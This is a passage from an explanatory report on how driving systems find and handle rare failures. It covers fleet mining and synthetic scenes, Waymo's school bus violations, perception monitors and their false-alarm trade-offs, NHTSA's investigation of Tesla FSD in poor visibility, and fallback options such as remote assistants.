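Newer tools generate the camera images with neural networks. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, which recreates a recorded failure as a synthetic scene and then varies the light, weather, road layout and position of obstacles. Genario can turn one failure on a clear day into hundreds of scenes with rain, snow, glare or darkness.

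Generated images may look convincing but contain errors that affect a detector. If the generator was trained on few examples of low sun on a wet road with worn paint, it has to fill in the details from other scenes, much as the driving network does. Mobileye says it wants generated scenes to extend real driving data rather than replace it. Developers would still need some real recordings of each combination to check the generated scenes.

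### Mining recordings from a fleet

Recordings from real roads contain conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but almost all of the recordings show routine driving. Mobileye receives uploads from more than 8 million vehicles every day, far too many for people to watch. Its Meteor tool, announced in May 2026 together with Genario, uses AI agents to search the uploads.

Meteor starts from a failure, such as an obstacle that the driving system did not detect, and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the proposed cause is that the system gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road. Meteor then searches the recordings for other scenes that fit this description. For this search, a network converts each scene into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for scenes with similar content. If the driving system also fails in the scenes found, Meteor selects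 some of them for training.

The tool looks for failures that recur. Mobileye says it does not look for "black swan" events, meaning essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions that developers cannot realistically train against. This is sensible, because a developer can't tell from a single example whether a fix works in general. But if the tail of rare events is heavy, unrepeatable combinations make up much of the remaining risk.

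The approach could still reduce that risk if many unrepeatable combinations share a cause. For example, distant lines can be too faint both when the paint is worn and the road is wet at sunset, and when the line is dusty and the concrete is pale at noon. A fix for faint distant lines would help in both cases. Mobileye has not published failure rates from before and after such a fix, so it is unclear how often this works.

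Fleet mining also depends on some sign that the car made a mistake, such as the driver grabbing the wheel or a second system producing a different output from the first. A car that follows the wrong line for two seconds and then returns to its lane may produce neither sign, which makes this kind of failure the hardest to collect.

Tesla reports a large gain from more varied training data. In November 2026, it began to release version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system. In the release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla says it trained part of the vision network on millions of internet videos, "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". It does not define a critical intervention in the notes, or give the earlier rate or the roads on which it measured the improvement. Even if the average did improve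 that much, the gain could come mostly from common situations.

### Why did Waymo's cars keep passing school buses?

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to fix a failure after finding it. The situation was not rare, and it had been recorded. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

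The following month, Waymo met with the school district in Austin, Texas, to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The violations continued, and Koopman cites the district's efforts, which Wired covered in March 2026, as an example of retraining that failed.

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations between the start of the school year and mid-January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four came after the update. Up to 20 therefore came in the roughly three months of school before the update, so it may have helped, but it did not solve the problem. None involved a collision, and Waymo says its cars safely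 handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

NHTSA later found that most incidents came after the update, but this does not show that the cars got worse, because the later period was much longer. The regulator's new inquiry will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

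At least one of those incidents had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on a violation in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote employee to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The immediate mistake was the employee's, although more training images of buses might have made that check unnecessary.

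Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad driving behavior harder to correct, because engineers cannot easily work out which training data will change it. Whether or not he is right, a developer cannot count a failure as fixed just because the training data now include it. The car also has to handle examples that were not used in the retraining, including buses with other light patterns and on other kinds of road.

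### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Testing cannot find every dangerous situation, so safety standards need another criterion for when a developer has done enough. The main standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a worn line. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

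The standard classifies situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous situations, developers can improve the system or restrict its use, and then test the result. For unknown ones, they have to search using methods such as those in this section and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard requires them to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk and to keep monitoring the system once it is on the road, but it does not require them to list every situation.

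Koopman similarly says the safety question "was never about catching them all", but about whether developers can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from reaching that point by training alone, if they can reach it at all.

A developer could use the Good–Turing estimate from the previous section to estimate how often new kinds of dangerous situation will occur. Suppose a fleet meets 50 dangerous situations in 100,000 hours, and ten of them are of kinds that occurred only once. The fleet would then be expected to meet a new kind about once every 10,000 hours. If one in 1,000 of these situations would injure someone, new kinds of situation would cause an injury about every 10 million hours. The developer can compare this rate with its criterion.

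The one-in-1,000 figure is the least reliable number in that calculation, because nobody has seen the situations it describes. The estimate also applies only to the roads and weather in which the fleet drove, and a software update can change it.

Developers can also reduce the unknown risk by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). In the model with 12 conditions, ruling out a single level, such as low sun ahead, removes 49 million combinations. It also removes every dangerous situation that depends on low sun combined with a factor nobody listed. However, drivers can then use the system less often, and the restriction works only if the car or its driver recognises the excluded condition in time.

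## Can a car tell that it has met something it cannot handle?

A car can sometimes tell, but not reliably. Monitoring software can detect some dazzled cameras and some unfamiliar scenes, but the monitors researchers have tested miss many failures and raise many false alarms. A car that recognised its limits in time could slow down, warn the driver or stop, even in a combination of conditions nobody had thought of, so a complete list of situations would be unnecessary.

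Koopman gives an example of a person avoiding a danger before knowing what it was. He once saw someone at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash.

To recognize a situation it cannot handle, a car has to notice when its sensors are degraded, for instance when glare washes out the image. It also has to notice when a clear image shows something unfamiliar, because a car with a clean camera can still follow a pavement seam as if it were a lane marking. It has to notice either problem early enough to act, and detecting fog half a second before a crash is too late.

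### Bad images and high scores

Software can first check the camera image for signs of degradation. It can count the pixels stuck at maximum brightness, measure how sharp the edges are, or look for a smudge that stays in one place while the scene moves. Developers can also train a network to recognise fog, dust and glare using images that people have labelled. These checks can be ambiguous, since an image with few edges may show fog or a snowy field on a clear day.

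Another approach is to warn the driver when the detector's confidence drops. This works when the lane line is faint but fails when something else looks more like a lane line than the real one does.

Suppose a very simple detector scores a strip by its difference in brightness from the road, c, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (c − 25) / 10

A brightness difference of 25 scores 50%, half-worn paint with a difference of 70 scores 98.9%, and good paint at 140 scores 99.999%. A sealed joint that reflects the low sun might have a difference of 180 and so score higher than good paint. The score depends on how far the strip lies on the "line" side of the boundary the detector has learned, not on whether the training data contained anything like that strip. Real networks use far more than brightness, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

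A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. The network in *WZPlanner* (2026), which plans paths through roadworks, had a lane F1 score of 0.97 in familiar simulated towns and 0.50 in unfamiliar ones, where it found only about half of the lines. In one unfamiliar town, lowering the confidence threshold for roadworks from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the F1 score for detecting them from 0.08 to 0.36, because the old threshold had discarded many roadworks that the network had found.

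### Asking a second model

Developers can also train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and compares the results.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such measures could predict dangerous plans. It scored each measure by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dangerous plan above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. With the planner UniAD, dropout scored 64% on recorded city driving and 50% in a simulator. The spread of an ensemble's planned paths also predicted collisions poorly.

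One likely reason is that networks trained on the same data have the same gaps, so they can all give the same wrong answer. They may also disagree harmlessly, for example about which of two free lanes to take.

Xiong and colleagues did better with a small network trained specifically to predict collisions. This monitor uses the planner's internal signals and the predicted paths of other road users, and it scored about 90% on the recorded driving. But in 11 to 21% of the collisions, the planner had never detected the other object. A simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others at the same false-alarm rate for both groups.

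Different types of sensor are less likely to share a blind spot. If the camera puts the lane centre 1 m to the left of where the map and satellite position put it, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. After roadworks, it may well be the map. The car can still slow down while it works out which is wrong. When heavy snow hides the paint from both camera and lidar, both may detect no line, which the car can at least use as a warning. It is dangerous when both indicate the same wrong path, because comparing them then gives no warning.

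### Unfamiliar scenes are not always dangerous

Out-of-distribution detection raises an alarm when the current scene is too unlike the training data. But a car may drive easily through a strange scene and have trouble with an ordinary one.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the novelty of the image was almost useless for predicting failures of an end-to-end planner. A monitor trained on examples of failure did much better, but its success was partly misleading because errors in the planned direction are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. On strongly curved paths, where these errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance. This is discouraging for lane centering, which also has the most trouble on bends.

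A monitor can instead judge what the car does in the scene. If one car stops for a sofa in the road and another drives into it, both met the same unusual scene, but only the second made a mistake. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to predict what the car should do, then compares this with what the car did.

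On 235 artificially generated clips, the two-step method missed 23% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct actions. A version that judged the video in a single step missed 46% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct actions. The two-step method needs some of the car's actual movement for its comparison, so it can only catch a mistake that has already begun.

Monitors can also have edge cases. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested one that detects misjudged encounters with other road users. The monitor raised two false alarms in 5.9 minutes of uneventful city driving and 60 in 8 minutes on unfamiliar highways. Its lane software relied on a yellow centre line, which those highways did not have, and could fit a lane in only 4.5% of the images.

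### How often does the dashboard miss a lost lane?

The best evidence from production cars comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared the dashboard's lane status with openpilot's confidence and estimated how often the status was wrong. Nobody had recorded, second by second, whether the lines were really hard to see, so they used a statistical method from medicine that estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. The three tests here were the dashboard status, openpilot's confidence, and strong steering by the driver.

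The model estimated that the lines were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds. The dashboard failed to report a lost lane in 53% of those seconds, and it reported one in 16% of the seconds when the lines were easier to perceive. The figures for 1,000 seconds of such driving are as follows.

| | Dashboard shows the lane as lost | Dashboard shows the lane as detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lines hard to perceive (130 s) | 61 s | 69 s |
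| Lines perceivable (870 s) | 139 s | 731 s |

Only about 30% of the "lost" reports came when the lines were hard to perceive. A driver who sees that many needless reports may start ignoring them.

Honda's dashboard missed 21% of the difficult seconds and gave false reports in 2% of the others. Toyota's missed 54% and gave false reports in 25%, and Hyundai's missed 56% and gave false reports in 11%. The Honda figures come from one model and 80 clips, and the makes were driven on different routes, but the results suggest that a production car can report more of the difficult seconds without raising more false alarms.

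When a dashboard reported a loss during a period of low openpilot confidence, it usually did so within a second. The main problem was therefore missing warnings rather than late ones. In 78% of the low-confidence seconds without a warning, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. The remaining 22% came to about 48 seconds per hour of driving.

The estimate depends heavily on openpilot, whose confidence matched the model's inferred condition much better than the dashboard did. If both cameras tend to fail on the same images, the 53% probably understates how much the dashboard misses. The recordings also come from a collection of difficult drives, so the rates don't apply to everyday driving.

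### Too many warnings or too late

Any monitor needs a threshold for handing over control. A strict threshold makes it react to the slightest doubt and hand over too often, while a loose one makes it hand over too late. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures the first problem by the driving time lost and the second by the hazard that remains with the monitor in place.

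In the earlier example of a bend with a 500 m radius, there may be little time for a warning. The car travels at 25 m/s and reaches the line 1.2 seconds after the bend begins. Its camera takes 20 images per second. Suppose that on a good road one image in 200 gets a low score by chance. A system that warned after a single low score would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Requiring three low scores in a row would take only about 0.15 seconds and, if the errors were independent, would reduce false alarms to about one every 111 hours.

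But low scores occur in consecutive images. A 9 m gap between dashes lasts 0.36 seconds, or about seven images, so the system has to wait longer than that to avoid warning at every gap. Waiting half a second leaves the driver 0.7 seconds, and waiting a full second, to allow for shadows and passing lorries, leaves 0.2 seconds. No threshold in this example gives the driver the average takeover time, because the evidence arrives too late. The system would have to react to the loss of the distant line before the bend, while the car was still well centred.

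Xiong and colleagues measured the same trade-off with their collision monitor on four planners. They counted an episode as dangerous when the planned path came within 1 m of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught 34 to 54% of the dangerous episodes, and with one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84%. Those rates amount to 30 and 120 false alarms per hour of driving. The recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to test a more tolerable rate such as one an hour.

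*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reports median warning times of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before simulated collisions, slightly longer than the average takeover time. The study compared monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%, which would mean about three minutes of false warnings per hour of safe driving.

Detectors can also add up weak evidence over several moments until the total crosses a threshold. This reduces false alarms, but detection is slower without a description of the change to look for. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the delay was 8.2 time steps with a full description of the change and 12.4 without one. Detection will probably be slower for an edge case that nobody has thought of.

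Some researchers set the threshold with a method called conformal calibration. They collect examples of unsafe driving, score them, and choose a threshold that catches, say, 90% of them. If future cases come from the same distribution, the monitor will also catch about 90% of those. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied a version of this method to two vision-language models in a simulator. The monitor caught 88 to 90% of unsafe cases, while the models' unaided answers caught 5% and 39%.

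The 90% guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the old ones, and edge cases do not. The paper acknowledges that different scenarios can affect performance. Developers can therefore use calibration to estimate how a monitor will perform on known kinds of trouble, but it offers no guarantee for new kinds.

Large models are also slow. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses an image in about half a second, once or twice per second, alongside the normal driving software. At one image per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s can cover up to 45 m in the 1.5 seconds between an event and the model's output. Such an observer could detect a road closure well ahead, but it would be too slow for a line that vanishes at the start of a bend.

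### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US government is investigating whether Tesla's camera-only production system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, can detect when it has reached its limits. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported that crash to the agency seven months later and the next day began developing an update to its degradation detection.

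On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and that the agency will also examine six more recent incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

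By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would not have affected the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated software. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there were probably more than nine such crashes.

In an April 2025 earnings call cited by NHTSA, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means that the network reads the sensor's raw values, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not where the sensor has saturated or where dust or fog blocks the view.

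In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence by 12 August. It wants a technical description of photon counting, the cars and software versions that have it, and Tesla's view of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

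Several of NHTSA's questions concern the threshold. The agency asks for the thresholds of two versions of the detection software, with their counts of missed and false detections. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real problems the software detects.

In another question, the agency asks Tesla for any studies behind a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real warning. The agency also asks whether certain public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

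Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis in October 2026, and by early December NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of the case.

These are visibility failures, and the agency does not say in any of its documents that a car crashed because it lost a painted line. The known problems mostly involve vehicles and people ahead. The case still matters for lane centering because glare and dust can hide paint as well as cars, and a driver needs the same warning either way.

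### Who or what takes over?

Recognising a problem helps only if the car can then do something safer. The three main fallbacks differ mostly in how much time they need.

| Fallback | Time needed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Alert driver | Often 1 to 3 seconds, sometimes much longer | A clear warning and a driver who is watching |
| Stop in a safe place | About 10 seconds from motorway speed with moderate braking | A usable path to somewhere other traffic will not hit the car |
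| Remote assistant | Tens of seconds or more in complex cases | A car that has asked for help and can wait safely |

An alert driver is the fastest safeguard when a car meets something it cannot handle, and the only one that most lane centering systems are designed around. Cars therefore check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla mainly uses a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in low sun, so the camera check can be weaker when glare hides a lane line.

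A driver may not be watching at all. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

A car must still steer while it brakes to a stop. From 30 m/s, stopping takes 150 m at 3 m/s², and 56 m even under hard braking at 8 m/s². The car in the earlier example, which kept going straight into a bend with a 1,000 m radius, touches the line after 41 m, so it would leave its lane before it stopped. One way to avoid this is to prepare a stopping path while the lines are still visible and keep it ready.

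Braking can prevent many crashes when a monitor detects the danger early enough. In Xiong and colleagues' simulated emergencies, braking to a stop when their monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate from 64% to 24%. For oncoming vehicles, the rate fell only from 85% to 56%. Nearly every scenario in the test was dangerous, so the results don't show what problems needless stops would cause in normal traffic.

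A stopped car can itself be a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in both crashes, the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is unclear whether the cars had stopped because they detected a problem. To stop safely, a car must find and reach a shoulder or a side street. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a planner that uses a vision-language model to choose such a place. An earlier method headed for a place that engineers had set in advance.

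Driverless taxis have no driver to warn, so they ask a remote assistant. Koopman considers this the most promising answer to edge cases and thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it. He sets four conditions for it to be safe:

- The car has to know when to ask. Koopman calls this "far from a solved problem", because machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases.
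- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. A live view may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign 400 m earlier.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem. Some companies may not let assistants move a car remotely.
- The company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot catch them. If an assistant says that a red light is green, the car is unlikely to find out in time.

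According to Koopman, the companies' chief executives say that the car does the driving and that the assistants' role is to give optional advice, like phoning a friend. He replies that assistants make decisions on which safety depends, such as what colour a traffic light is. The school bus violation in Austin in January 2026 supports him. The Waymo car was driving itself, but it drove past the bus after an employee gave it a wrong answer.

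Staffing is also difficult. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, an average of 33 cars need an assistant at any moment. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 300 cars ask at once, the company needs nine times as many assistants, or most of the cars must wait where they are. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.
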